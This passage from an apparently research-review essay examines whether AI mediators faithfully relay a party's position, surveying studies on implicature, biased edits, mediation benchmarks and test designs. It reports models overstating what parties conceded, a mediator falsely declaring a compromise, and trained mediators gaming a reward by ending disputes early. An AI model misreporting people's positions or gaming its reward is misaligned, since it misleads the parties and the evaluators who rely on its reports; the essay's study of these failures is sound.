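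To see how common such changes were, Abdulhai and colleagues used software that places texts with similar meanings close together. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them much further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. In the examples the researchers discuss, the models' edits made the essays more favourable to the technology.

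This evidence is weaker than the example. The software also responds to style, so an essay can move a long way because it sounds more formal, even if its argument stays the same. The models were also given the expert's comments and may have been following the ones about content. The study does show that telling a model to change only the grammar doesn't guarantee that it will change nothing else.

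Some of the stylistic changes matter for a relay anyway. Even with minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, and in general they replaced personal experience with logical and statistical arguments. "I could see my breath in the kitchen" might come out as "Inadequate heating significantly reduced the habitability of the property." The landlord could dispute the second sentence more easily, and he would learn what it was like to live there only from the first.

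Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who had the model write much of the text than among people who had no access to it. The researchers conclude that the model kept people's real opinions out of their essays. That may be true, but participants chose how much to use the model, and someone with no strong opinion on the question has more reason to let it write the essay.

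A pull towards neutrality would be awkward in a mediator because it looks like fairness. If the tenant thinks the landlord should pay and the mediator reports that she "sees both sides", the mediator has left out her position while trying to be even-handed.

### Reading "some" with more or less thought

Noticing what a person implied is a separate skill from keeping her words. A mediator needs this skill even if it never relays an implication, because it can't ask the tenant whether "some" means "not all" unless it has noticed that the landlord might hear the word that way.

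Many current models can reason at length before they answer, and users or companies can choose how much. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research disagreed about whether this reasoning helps models understand implicatures. Studies in 2023 found that prompting models to reason step by step helped, but a 2024 study found that it encouraged literal interpretations.

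Kou and colleagues tested 40 open reasoning models and seven closed ones. They gave a model a sentence such as "Some boys play" and checked whether it inferred that the speaker believes not all boys play. They then varied only how long the model could reason.

With more thinking, 30 of the 40 open models became more literal about "some", "or" or both, meaning that they were less likely to infer "not all" from "some" or "not both" from "or". In Qwen3 32B, the share of "not all" answers fell by 51 percentage points. In GPT-5, it fell by 21 points between the lowest and highest thinking settings, but in DeepSeek-V4 it rose. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose when the question required a yes or no but fell slightly when there were three options.

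To find out when a model's answer changed, the researchers interrupted its reasoning at different points and made it answer. Qwen3 8B chose "not all" 36% of the time before any reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) and 1% by the end. It seems to have considered what a speaker would normally mean, then rejected that reading when it checked what the word strictly entails.

More thinking did help models with implications that depend on the situation. If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the answer is "I wore gloves", the listener has to work out that this means no. On one collection of indirect answers, Qwen3 8B's accuracy rose by 17.5 points with thinking turned on.

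Neither interpretation of "some" is a mistake, as Kou and colleagues acknowledge, so these results show which one models tend to use, not how often they are wrong. But the interpretation could affect the tenant. Suppose the landlord asks the mediator, "Is she after the whole month?" A model might answer "no" after brief reasoning and "possibly" after longer reasoning. The tenant doesn't know how much reasoning the company has set the model to do, and the company may have chosen that setting to save money.

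Both answers would also settle something she left open. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a broader version of this problem, in which a model picks one interpretation of a term when several are legitimate. If she said "some" because she wanted the landlord to name a figure first, the mediator should tell him that she hasn't said how much, and ask her.

### Recognizing an implication or guessing it

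A good listener also notices when a speaker takes an implication back. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) built a set of 271 implicatures, each followed by a remark that cancels or weakens it. In one, Bo asks Aya whether any help is needed. Aya says that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, which implies that Bo could do it, then adds that Cai must have got round to it by now.

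The researchers compared people with a range of models, including GPT-5.4 and open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The best models did as well as people on "some" and on implied causes in newspaper articles, but worse than people on conversation. With short invented exchanges, people recognized 91% of the implicatures and the best model, GPT-5.4 with thinking turned on, recognized 81%. With excerpts from real telephone calls, people scored 78%, Llama 3.3 70B scored 60%, and the other leading models scored below chance.

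The gap between people and models on real calls may be smaller than it looks, because the models faced a stricter test. People rated how likely each implied statement was, and an implicature counted as recognized if the ratings were above those people's own average. Models had to favour "true" over "false". Some of the implications are also rather weak. When one speaker says "We're close to the golf course", the right answer is that they play golf near their home. A mediator that declined to draw that conclusion would get no credit here, but it would be better than one that told the other side that the speaker plays golf.

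In a control experiment, the researchers removed the conversation and asked the models whether the implied statement was true anyway. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B got every implicature of "some" right without seeing what the speaker said. One of the statements was that not all places charge tax on something, and "not all" is probably true of most things. A model can therefore score perfectly on such a test by saying what is likely to be true, without doing any interpretation.

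The difference between an implicature and a guess matters a great deal for a mediator. "She isn't asking for all of January's rent" is a reasonable guess about any tenant whose boiler was out for three weeks. If the model would have produced that sentence before reading her message, it is still a guess even if it turns out to be right, because it isn't based on anything she conveyed.

The models also had trouble revising their interpretations in response to later remarks. On the real telephone calls, people both recognized the implicature and lowered their confidence in it after the cancelling remark in 72% of cases. The best model, Qwen3 32B with thinking, did so in 40%. GPT-5.4's confidence nearly always stayed the same when the next remark was irrelevant, as it should, but moved in the right direction only 32% of the time when the remark strengthened or weakened the implication. The researchers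 had to estimate GPT-5.4's confidence from ten answers per question, so they would have missed small changes. Even so, the models they tested didn't always lower their confidence after remarks that flatly denied the implication.

People in disputes often take back something they said or implied earlier, and they often do it indirectly. The tenant might say on Monday that she may move out in June, and on Thursday that her sister has rented the spare room to someone else. A person would suspect that the June move was now in doubt. An AI mediator that missed the connection would keep telling the landlord about a move she has probably given up, and could quote her own words as support.

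### Filling in the rest of a person's views

A model that relies on what is probably true may also attribute to the tenant what people like her usually think. Some of the evidence suggests this. The essays about self-driving cars all drifted in a similar direction after models edited them, and the opinions that Habermolt's agents wrote on their own for absent users were often alike.

A model's own opinions seem to matter less. Belem and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with each scientific finding. The answers had no meaningful connection to which findings the models had made firmer or weaker. So a mediator that agrees with the tenant won't necessarily overstate her case.

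None of these experiments counted what else a model attributed to a person after learning one of her opinions or which group she belonged to. An AI mediator in a rental dispute knows from the start which party is the tenant and which is the landlord. Many tenants do blame their landlords for broken boilers, so a mediator that added "She blames you for the boiler" would often be right. It would be wrong about the tenants who don't, and the landlord would have no reason to doubt it, since he has heard the same complaint before.

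When a dispute involves many people, the mediator also has to decide whose views to leave out. Suppose twelve tenants share the boiler. Eight want some rent back, three would rather have a new boiler, and one wants rent back only if the landlord promises not to raise it next year. "The tenants want a rent reduction" represents the eight fairly. The Habermas Machine's treatment of minorities suggests that the three might also be represented reasonably well. The twelfth tenant sides with the majority, but her condition could easily be left out if summaries of disputes are like the clinical ones. The landlord might then pay all twelve and raise the rent next year, without knowing that she had agreed only on the condition that it stayed the same.

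## Does interpretation by an AI mediator help the parties?

Mediators who reframe what people say usually argue that it helps settle more disputes, because a demand is easier to accept when someone has softened and explained it. Researchers have begun to test AI mediators that do this. Whether these mediators help depends on whether the goal is for the parties to reach an agreement, feel satisfied with it, or correctly understand what the other side wants, since these don't always occur together.

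Suppose a tenant says only that she might move out, and the mediator tells her landlord, "She'll take £200 and be out by the end of June." The landlord pays at once, the tenant is delighted with the money, and both give the mediator five stars. In July she is still there. She had never agreed to leave, but neither the payment nor the ratings would have revealed that.

### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

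In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) ran a live experiment in which people played an online seller in a dispute with a buyer. The buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, thinks the wrong one arrived, and wants a refund. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and they have to settle the refund, both reviews and any apologies.

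Each seller first divided 100 points among these issues to show how much each one mattered, and could earn up to $3 extra by doing well on them. The 164 sellers were people, but GPT-4o played every buyer, always with the same priorities. An AI mediator joined 55 of the disputes, a human mediator joined 50, and 59 had no mediator. The human mediators were online workers, not professional mediators. In the AI-mediated disputes, a small GPT-5 model rated the need for help out of ten after each message, and the full GPT-5 wrote to the parties when the rating was above seven.

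Both kinds of mediator could see how the two sides had divided their points, so neither mediator had to infer from a seller's words that, say, he cared more about his reviews than about the refund. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can work out people's interests from what they say, which is what the tenant's mediator would have to do. Even the points were only a rough guide to sellers' priorities, since the two sets of priorities correlated at only 0.58 when sellers divided the points again afterwards.

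The clearest benefit was emotional. Hale and Gratch had another model score the sellers' messages for emotion on a scale from 0 to 1. Negative emotion fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 after them, and positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Neither changed significantly around the human mediators' messages, or at the points in unmediated disputes where the AI mediator would have stepped in. The scores are imprecise, since they matched people's ratings moderately well for anger but hardly at all for fear or sadness. A calmer seller also isn't necessarily better informed, since he might calm down because a mediator told him the buyer is sorry, even if that isn't true.

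The evidence on agreement is weaker. A party walked away in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

Hale and Gratch also looked at joint gains, which people achieve by giving way on what matters less to them in return for what matters more. They measured these gains by adding the buyer's and seller's points from the outcome. The more the two sides' priorities differed, and so the more room they had to trade, the better the AI mediator did compared with the human ones. This result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). A dispute that ended in a walkout counted as zero points, so the measure reflects both whether the parties reached a deal and how good the deal was.

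Any advantage the AI mediator had may have come from proposing deals rather than restating positions. It suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one message it summed up what each side wanted, then asked whether they would consider a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid the postage, or a partial refund if the buyer kept it. A human mediator in the same position told both sides they would have to compromise. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to test a mediator that restates positions but doesn't propose deals.

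Hale and Gratch report no results on whether the sellers were satisfied or understood the buyer correctly. A model played the buyer, so there was no human buyer who could say they had been misunderstood.

### Judging a mediator from outside

The jersey dispute comes from KODIS, a public collection of conversations in which pairs of people act it out. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 and novice human mediators go through finished conversations and decide when to step in and what to write. The researchers then showed 106 other people one of 20 disputes each, with an AI intervention and a human one, without saying which was which. Of these people, 71 preferred the AI's intervention and 35 preferred the human's. On average, they also rated the AI's intervention as more likely to lead to a resolution (7.4 out of 10, against 6.3 for the human's).

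These people could read the conversation up to that point, so they might have noticed an obvious misquotation, but the questions were about timing, justification and the chances of a resolution. The buyer and seller, who knew what they had meant, never saw the messages.

People who know a dispute from the inside can notice things that outsiders miss. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2025) describes interviews in which 14 Wikipedia editors each read a real dispute between editors, summarized it, and then reviewed an AI summary. The editors cared about details such as who had broken a rule and how good the sources were, and they said the AI summaries often left out elements specific to their community.

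In a second study, Hale and colleagues collected 98 new disputes in which a human novice mediated live. The novices seem to have made little difference. The parties settled 81% of disputes when the mediator spoke and 77% when the mediator stayed silent. The mediators rated their own help more highly than the buyers and sellers did, which is a reason not to rely on a mediator's impression of how a session went.

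The researchers then asked GPT-4o when it would have stepped in. In the half of disputes where the human's timing was closest to the model's, 11% ended in a walkout, compared with 29% in the other half. The parties in the closer half were also more satisfied with the outcome, the process and their relationship.

The link between matching the model's timing and fewer walkouts doesn't establish that mediating like the model helps. The timing also counted as a perfect match when neither the human nor the model stepped in, which is most likely in a calm dispute that would have settled anyway. A second measure avoids this problem by leaving out disputes in which the human said nothing and comparing the human's and the model's reasons for speaking. Closer matches on this measure also predicted fewer walkouts. This is better evidence, though disputes that are easy to settle may also be ones where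 the right reason to speak is obvious. No AI took part in these 98 disputes, so they can't show how people react when an AI restates their position.

### Feeling understood

In October 2022, Argyle, Bail and colleagues tested AI rewording by pairing 1,574 Americans with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws (*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, 2023). In some pairs, GPT-3 occasionally intercepted one person's messages and suggested three alternatives. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them, or keep the original. Writers accepted about two thirds of the rewordings.

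Partners who received at least one reworded message rated the conversation about four percentage points higher on a scale that covered feeling respected, heard and understood. They also became somewhat more willing to respect opponents' right to argue for their views. The assistant didn't change anyone's position on guns, and the researchers found no lasting effect when they followed up nearly three months later.

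The writers saw every suggestion and chose what to send, so the experiment doesn't support softening the tenant's message without telling her.

It also measured whether people felt understood, not whether their partners understood them. Someone who sends GPT-3's summary of an opponent's view may have barely read it. The opponent will still feel understood, even though GPT-3 did most of the interpretation.

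Argyle and colleagues grouped the messages by topic and found that the reworded ones covered the same topics in the same proportions. This check would not detect a weakened demand, because "Ban assault rifles" and "Maybe we could limit assault rifles" are about the same topic. The researchers also found that the rewordings people chose contained more hedges and more expressions of agreement than the messages they replaced. For their purposes this was a sign of success. In a rent dispute, "I agree that boilers break, but perhaps I could have some rent back" is friendlier than what the tenant wrote, but it also concedes a point that the landlord can use against the tenant.

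A more recent experiment bears on the same question, though it isn't a replication. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, used a language model to vary political messages, then studied how people in the United States and Britain replied. Messages that gave better justifications, had a better tone and showed willingness to compromise made a high-quality reply roughly 1.6 to 2 times as likely. They also made people more open to other viewpoints but didn't change their own views.

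The researchers chose how willing to compromise each message would sound. If the effect carries over to disputes, a mediator that invents a willingness to compromise will tend to get a better response than one that reports the party's real position. This will look like good mediation, at least until the other side asks for a compromise the party never offered.

### Whose offer is it?

Mediators have a reason to change who an offer seems to come from, because people tend to think less of a proposal when they learn it came from their opponent. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation. In a study from the 1980s, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked Americans about a plan for cutting nuclear weapons. People were much more likely to think the plan acceptable for their country if they believed it came from Ronald Reagan rather than Mikhail Gorbachev. When the researchers attributed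 it to neutral analysts, people found it nearly as acceptable as when it was attributed to Reagan.

Suppose the landlord offers £150. The tenant would have been happy with that the day before, but she may now turn it down because she takes the offer as a sign that he is afraid of having to pay more. A mediator that foresees this might instead present the figure as its own idea ("Would £150 be fair?"). She may well say yes, which would settle the dispute.

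However, her suspicion is partly rational. An offer is evidence about what the person making it can afford and expects to lose. If she knows that the landlord has offered £150, she can treat that sum as secure and ask for £250, but if she thinks the mediator came up with the figure, she may worry that he will refuse to pay even £150, and accept it gratefully. By hiding where the number came from, the mediator may have removed a bias, but it has also withheld a fact she could have used.

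Mediators can get much of the same benefit honestly by using a mediator's proposal. The mediator chooses a figure, puts it to both parties, and asks each to answer in private. The mediator announces the answers only if both accept, so neither has made a concession if the other refuses. This attributes nothing false to anyone as long as the mediator chose the figure, but it would be a lie to present the landlord's offer as a mediator's proposal.

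Even a real proposal can reveal information about the other side. The AI mediator in the jersey experiment suggested packages after seeing both sides' points. If it proposes a partial refund, a seller who knows it has seen the buyer's points may suspect that the buyer would accept one.

### What the benchmarks reward

Two recent benchmarks for AI mediators closely track whether the parties come to agree, but neither directly penalizes a mediator for misstating a party's position. Developers use benchmarks to compare models and sometimes to train them, so a mistake that a benchmark doesn't penalize is likely to persist.

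*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School, on subjects such as a hospital's drug policy and water rights in a drought. Language models play all the parties. Another model works out each party's attitude to each issue from what that party says, then scores how far the parties agree. A mediator does well if agreement rises, if it rises faster after the mediator speaks, and if the mediator steps in soon after agreement drops.

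When the simulated parties were stubborn, agreement rose by 10.7 percentage points with a mediator designed to be socially intelligent, 7.0 with a generic AI mediator and 6.8 with no mediator. When the parties preferred to avoid conflict, agreement rose by 13.3 points with the socially intelligent mediator and 17.5 with no mediator, so intervening doesn't always help.

A model also marks each intervention on how well it deals with differing perceptions, negative emotions, faulty reasoning and breakdowns in communication. To get full marks for communication, the mediator must have "reframed the conversation constructively". The marking scheme has no item for whether the mediator stated a party's position correctly. The item on perceptions comes closest, because it rewards clearing up misunderstandings, and the model might take off marks if it detected an error. The agreement score might also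 fall if a party protested. But an error that neither the model nor the parties detect does not lower the mediator's scores.

Accuracy could even lower measured agreement. Liu and colleagues found that agreement often fell right after highly rated interventions, and they suggest that a good mediator sometimes has to reveal a hidden disagreement. Telling the landlord "She hasn't decided about June" may do this, whereas telling him "She's leaving in June" keeps him happy.

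The benchmark's data on the parties' attitudes isn't fully reliable either. When people checked 200 of the attitudes the model had extracted, they judged 11% wrong and were unsure about another 5.5%.

*ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds its benchmark from 972 real Chinese cases, including quarrels between neighbours and disputes over wages. Language models again play the parties. A mediator scores well if another model judges that it has resolved the dispute, and if it does so in few turns. A further measure, MAD, tracks how far each party moves from denying all responsibility towards accepting a settlement.

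One of their examples comes very close to a misattributed concession. Mr Li's cats attacked Mrs Qiu's dog, and when she kicked at them, they bit and scratched her. Mr Li says he will accept only partial responsibility. The mediator, a version of ChatGPT, concludes that he "bears the main responsibility" and tells them both that they have agreed to compromise. The benchmark counts the dispute as resolved and gives the mediator the full reward. In a comparison dialogue, a mediator that the researchers had trained received the same reward after taking two more turns to get both parties to accept that Mr Li would pay part of Mrs Qiu's medical costs.

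Wei and colleagues use the example to show why their extra measure is necessary, and MAD does score the two dialogues differently, at 1.5 for ChatGPT and 3.0 for the trained mediator. But ChatGPT lost points because Mr Li's position had barely changed, not because it had overstated what he accepted. Its score would have been just as low if it had correctly reported that he accepted only part of the blame, and higher if he had shrugged and said "Fine".

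This matters more when the same reward trains the mediator. The researchers' own model resolved 77% of its test cases before they trained it on the reward and 91% afterwards. They also observed mediators exploiting the reward by ending conversations before addressing everyone's claims. A mediator could learn to overstate what people have accepted, since that also makes a dispute look resolved.

Wei and colleagues wrote a test for misstated positions. It checks whether a dialogue preserves the parties' original claims "without introducing hallucinated arguments", and whether amounts and other details match the record. They used it to assess whether their dataset was faithful to the real cases, but didn't apply it to the mediators.

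## How can fair representation be tested?

The most obvious way to test whether a mediator misstates a party's position is to compare its restatement with her own words. A tester can also ask her whether the restatement is right, check whether it could pass for the words of someone who holds her view, or ask the other party what he now thinks she wants. A mediator could do well on any one of these tests and still treat her badly.

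### Claim by claim

In claim-by-claim scoring, the tester splits a relay into single claims and gives each one a label:

- Stated: the party said it, in these or equivalent words.
- Entailed: it must be true if what she said is true.
- Implied: she conveyed it without stating it.
- Inferred: someone might guess it from her message, but she neither stated nor conveyed it.
- Contradicted: it conflicts with what she said.

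The tester also notes whether each claim restates one of hers, and if so whether it sounds more or less certain.

The tenant made three claims: she would like some of January's rent back, the boiler was out for three weeks, and she may move out in June. The misleading relay also contains three. "She accepts that she owes the rest" and "She blames you for the boiler" are inferred, and neither restates anything she said. "She is leaving in June" restates her remark about June too firmly. That gives three scores:

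- Added share = relay claims that are inferred or contradicted and restate nothing of hers ÷ all relay claims = 2 ÷ 3 = 67%
- Omitted share = her claims that the relay leaves out ÷ all her claims = 2 ÷ 3 = 67%
- Changed-strength share = restated claims that sound more or less certain than hers ÷ all restated claims = 1 ÷ 1 = 100%

The omitted share is surprising because the relay adds so much she didn't say that its omissions are easy to overlook. It doesn't mention how long the boiler was out or that she wants money back.

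These formulas don't count implied claims as additions, and people who think a mediator should keep to a party's words would object. For example, a mediator might say, "She'd like some of January's rent back, but not all of it, because the boiler was out for three weeks. She may move out in June." Two of the five claims here ("not all of it" and "because") are implied, so the added share is 0% or 40%, depending on whether implied claims count as additions. A tester should report both figures.

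The added share is close to the reverse of FActScore, an established score. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes how FActScore breaks a text into small facts and reports the proportion that the evidence supports. It does not measure omissions, so a relay containing only "She may move out in June" would get full marks.

The scores also depend on how finely the tester splits the text. Dividing "She blames you for the boiler" into "The boiler broke down", which is true, and "She thinks that was your fault" would lower the added share from 67% to 50%, even though the landlord reads the same words. *Don't Scroll Back* (2026) gives a model instructions for splitting summaries of conversations into claims. These reduce the problem by forbidding trivial facts such as "the issue existed" and requiring each claim to keep any negation, condition or cause that affects whether it is true.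 But *Attributable by Construction* (2026) notes that researchers haven't settled how small a claim should be, and that rewriting a claim to stand alone can make it impossible to check. Its system therefore stores each claim beside an exact quotation from the source, which would suit a mediator too.

Even with an agreed list of claims, people may label them differently. In *Entailed Between the Lines*, Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) labelled 200 statements as explicit, implied, neutral or contradictory, with three people judging each. Their agreement score was 0.711, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is good, but the labellers were the six researchers themselves, who had practised together. Their "implied" label also covers anything that takes an extra mental step, so they didn't have to separate what a speaker implied from what a reader might guess. In one example, Jeanette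 tries many times to resolve a problem with a noisy neighbour, then reluctantly files a complaint, and the researchers count it as implied that she thinks bad neighbours should be held accountable. By that standard, "She blames you for the boiler" might also count as implied, and the tester would let through the claim that does the damage. Changes in how strongly a claim is worded are even harder to label, because people often disagree about which of two wordings sounds surer.

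Checking claims one at a time can't detect that they are in a misleading order. Suppose the tenant emails the landlord about the boiler, gets no answer and then calls the council. If the mediator writes "She called the council. You didn't answer her emails", both claims are true, but the landlord seems to have stopped answering because she called the council.

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) turned this trick into a test by having a model retell the events of 1,303 book and television episode summaries in a misleading order. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, FActScore got 50 at telling the true versions from the misleading ones. The best method, in which GPT-4o mini compared the whole texts, got 64. Newer models would probably do better at comparing whole texts, but they won't help methods that ignore the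 order of events.

### When a model does the checking

Labelling thousands of relays by hand is slow, so testers often give the job to a language model. In November 2026, Kaliutau examined how well models do this, using 80 short English passages with one planted change in each. Forty of the changes affected how possible or certain something was ("may" became "will"), 29 affected frequency or quantity ("some streams" became "all streams"), and 11 affected precision ("roughly 1.5 percent" became "exactly 1.5 percent").

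Four models judged whether each altered passage kept the meaning of the original, under three conditions:

- Bare edit: only the planted change differed from the original.
- Rewrite: Gemma 4 31B, which was also one of the four judges, had reworded the rest of the passage too, keeping the altered sentence word for word.
- Checklist: the judges saw the same rewrites, with instructions to check factual claims, qualifications, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and causes.

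The judges should have rejected every altered passage. These are the numbers they wrongly approved, out of the usable verdicts:

| Judge | Bare edit | Rewrite | Rewrite with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

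On passages with a usable verdict in both conditions, rewording the surrounding text raised false approvals by 60.0 percentage points for DeepSeek, 35.1 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 23.3 for GLM. The checklist then reduced them by 76.0 points for DeepSeek, 54.5 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 24.0 for GLM. No judge rejected a rewrite after approving the bare edit.

The judges sometimes noticed the change and approved the rewrite anyway. One passage began "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the planted change turned "often" into "always". DeepSeek rejected the bare edit but approved the rewrite, calling the change a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". When given the checklist, it rejected the same rewrite because of that shift.

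This is a problem for anyone who wants a model to check relays, because a mediator usually rewords the whole message. The judge then has to work in the harder condition, where a firmer "June" sits among sentences that have all changed a little. The checklist is a simple remedy, but it may work less well than the table suggests. The only faithful alternatives the judges were given were copies of the original with a heading added, so nobody tested whether a judge with the checklist would also reject a good paraphrase. GLM with the checklist rejected eight of 77 passages whose only change was the heading, so the checklist may make judges too strict.

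In a review of 24 of the rewrites, 20 had a possible change of meaning besides the planted one. That makes it worse that the judges approved so many, but it also means that some of the rejections under the checklist may have been unrelated to the planted change.

The study also has more ordinary limits. Of the 960 planned verdicts, 36 were missing or unusable, and only three of the eight comparisons met the standards for completeness and reliability that Kaliutau had set in advance. None of the eight would change direction even if every missing verdict had gone the other way. One model wrote all the rewrites, each judge gave one verdict per passage and condition, and none of the passages came from a dispute. Kaliutau also chose passages where the change was clear, so the figures don't measure how often checkers miss such changes in practice.

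### Asking the party

In an endorsement test, a tester asks the person whether the relay is right. The test should include at least two questions, because a relay can be accurate but incomplete. The tester might ask the tenant, "Does this say anything you didn't mean?" and "Does it leave out anything you wanted him to know?", and have her answer each on a scale. She can catch errors that nobody else could, such as a motive that fits her message but isn't hers.

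Her endorsement is an imperfect measure of accuracy, though, because people often accept rewordings that make them sound more extreme or more confident than they are. They may also forgive an error if the rest is right. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) studied four collections of summaries that people had marked as faithful or unfaithful to a source. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. The researchers had five models check every sentence, then tested whether people's verdicts followed the worst sentence in each summary or the average across its sentences. On two collections, the verdicts followed the average more closely with all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five.

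That could happen because the models made mistakes, so a person checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had approved, and found that 61 were unfaithful. Someone could likewise approve a relay with five accurate sentences and an invented concession. Asking the tenant about each claim that could hurt her is therefore better than asking her for an overall rating.

An average rating can also hide a person who was poorly represented. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a collection of 3,000 opinions and 4,500 judgments of how well a summary represents an individual's view. The researchers trained a small model to predict such judgments, used it to compare 18 language models, and found that the summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. If twelve tenants share a boiler and eleven of them endorse the relay, it scores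 92%, but the twelfth may be the one whose condition the mediator dropped. Reporting the lowest rating as well as the average would make her low rating visible. Predicting ratings with a model is much cheaper than asking people, but the model will probably reproduce their oversights.

### Passing for someone who holds the view

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a political version on Econlib in 2011, after the economist Paul Krugman suggested that liberals can state conservative views but conservatives can't state liberal ones. Multicore's *Ideological Turing Tests* quotes the procedure, in which Caplan, a libertarian, would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room. Liberal readers would question them for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal.

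In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) ran a version of the test with 203 people, mainly to see whether arguing for the other side makes people less hostile to it. Judges decided which participant had argued better and which was pretending, and a participant had to do well on both to win. It would be useful to judge relays on these two questions separately too, because a mediator that invents a clever argument about what heating is worth might win on argument and still sound nothing like the tenant.

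Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists passing the ideological Turing test among its aims for Claude, and explains this as describing each side's views "in ways that side would recognize and support". But in the evaluation published with it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the main grader and one of the models tested, and nobody asked people who held the views whether they recognized them in the models' answers.

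To run the test on a relay, a tester would put it into the first person, mix it with messages from real tenants, and ask other tenants to pick out the fake. "I blame you for the boiler" would pass easily because many tenants would say it, and the judges couldn't know that this tenant wouldn't. Nearly every position in a dispute about one flat and one boiler is idiosyncratic, and Caplan conceded, in a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, that the test isn't perfect, "especially for highly idiosyncratic views".

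A caricature can seem more real than the original. In *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (2025), people rated how human partisan comments seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. Comments by a model trained on partisan material scored 3.87, and real ones scored 3.71. The model also tended to become more extreme when responding to polarized discussions.

Judges who know the person are better at telling real replies from imitations. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of a volunteer's private messages to build several imitations, all based on a small open model. Judges ranked the real replies and the imitations by how likely each was to have come from the volunteer. Five strangers, who had read a short profile, ranked one of the imitations above the real replies. Seven friends put the real replies first more often than any imitation. The study had only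 one volunteer and a dozen judges, but the pattern makes sense. The landlord is closer to a stranger, and even the tenant's friends may know how she writes without knowing what she wants from him.

The test also needs many rounds. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), people chatted with one of the researchers and with an AI system imitating that researcher, without knowing which was which. They identified the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight. If people really could tell the difference 65% of the time, a tester would need roughly 85 rounds to have a good chance of detecting it. A mediator may therefore pass a 20-round test only because the test was too short.

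### What the other party now believes

An uptake test measures how accurately the landlord understands the tenant's position after seeing the relay. The tester asks the tenant privately what she wants and thinks, shows the landlord the relay, asks him the same questions about her, and compares the answers.

Part of any gap will come from him. He may distrust tenants or read carelessly, so a second landlord should read the tenant's own message for comparison. Suppose all three rate how true some statements are, from 0 to 100:

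| Statement about the tenant | Tenant's own answer | Landlord who read her message | Landlord who read the relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| She will leave in June. | 50 | 55 | 95 |
| She thinks the breakdown was your fault. | 10 | 40 | 80 |
| She accepts that you can keep the rest of the rent. | 20 | 50 | 90 |

A standard way to combine the gaps is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large mistakes more weight. The error is 25 for the landlord who read her message and 63 for the one who read the relay. The 38-point difference is a fair estimate of the harm the relay did, though a real test would need many landlords.

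*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) used this measure on mediators themselves. Thirty-eight students prepared for a dispute among flatmates about chores, guests and quiet hours by talking for 8 to 10 minutes with an AI mediator or a professional human one. The mediators then estimated the students' preferences. The AI's estimates were more accurate, with an error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the humans, but the experiment didn't test whether the AI could convey those preferences to somebody else.

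The experiment also raises the question of when to ask the tenant. Students who talked to the AI mediator rated the disputed issues as slightly more important afterwards (by 0.20 points on a five-point scale), while those who talked to a human rated them as less important (by 0.36). If the conversation changes what the tenant wants, a relay can match her position at the end but not at the beginning. Asking her at both points would at least reveal the change.

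In a similar comparison in the British experiment by Röttger and colleagues, readers found the writers 3.7 points out of 100 less angry and 9.6 points more optimistic in the AI-assisted paragraphs. A claim-by-claim test would probably miss the change in anger, because every claim could still be there, but the change would matter to a landlord deciding how soon he has to reply. In a follow-up study, instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly reduce its tendency to make the position seem more extreme.

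The main danger of an uptake test is that it can reward a mediator for revealing secrets. If the tenant would settle for £150 and the landlord guesses £150 after reading the relay, his answer is accurate, but she has lost her bargaining position. The questions should therefore cover only what she has agreed to let him know, since the best answer about anything she is keeping back is "I don't know".

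### A proposal for a test set

The following design is a proposal that nobody has built or run. It combines claim-by-claim scoring, endorsement and uptake. It leaves out recognition, which suits the views of groups better than one tenant's position.

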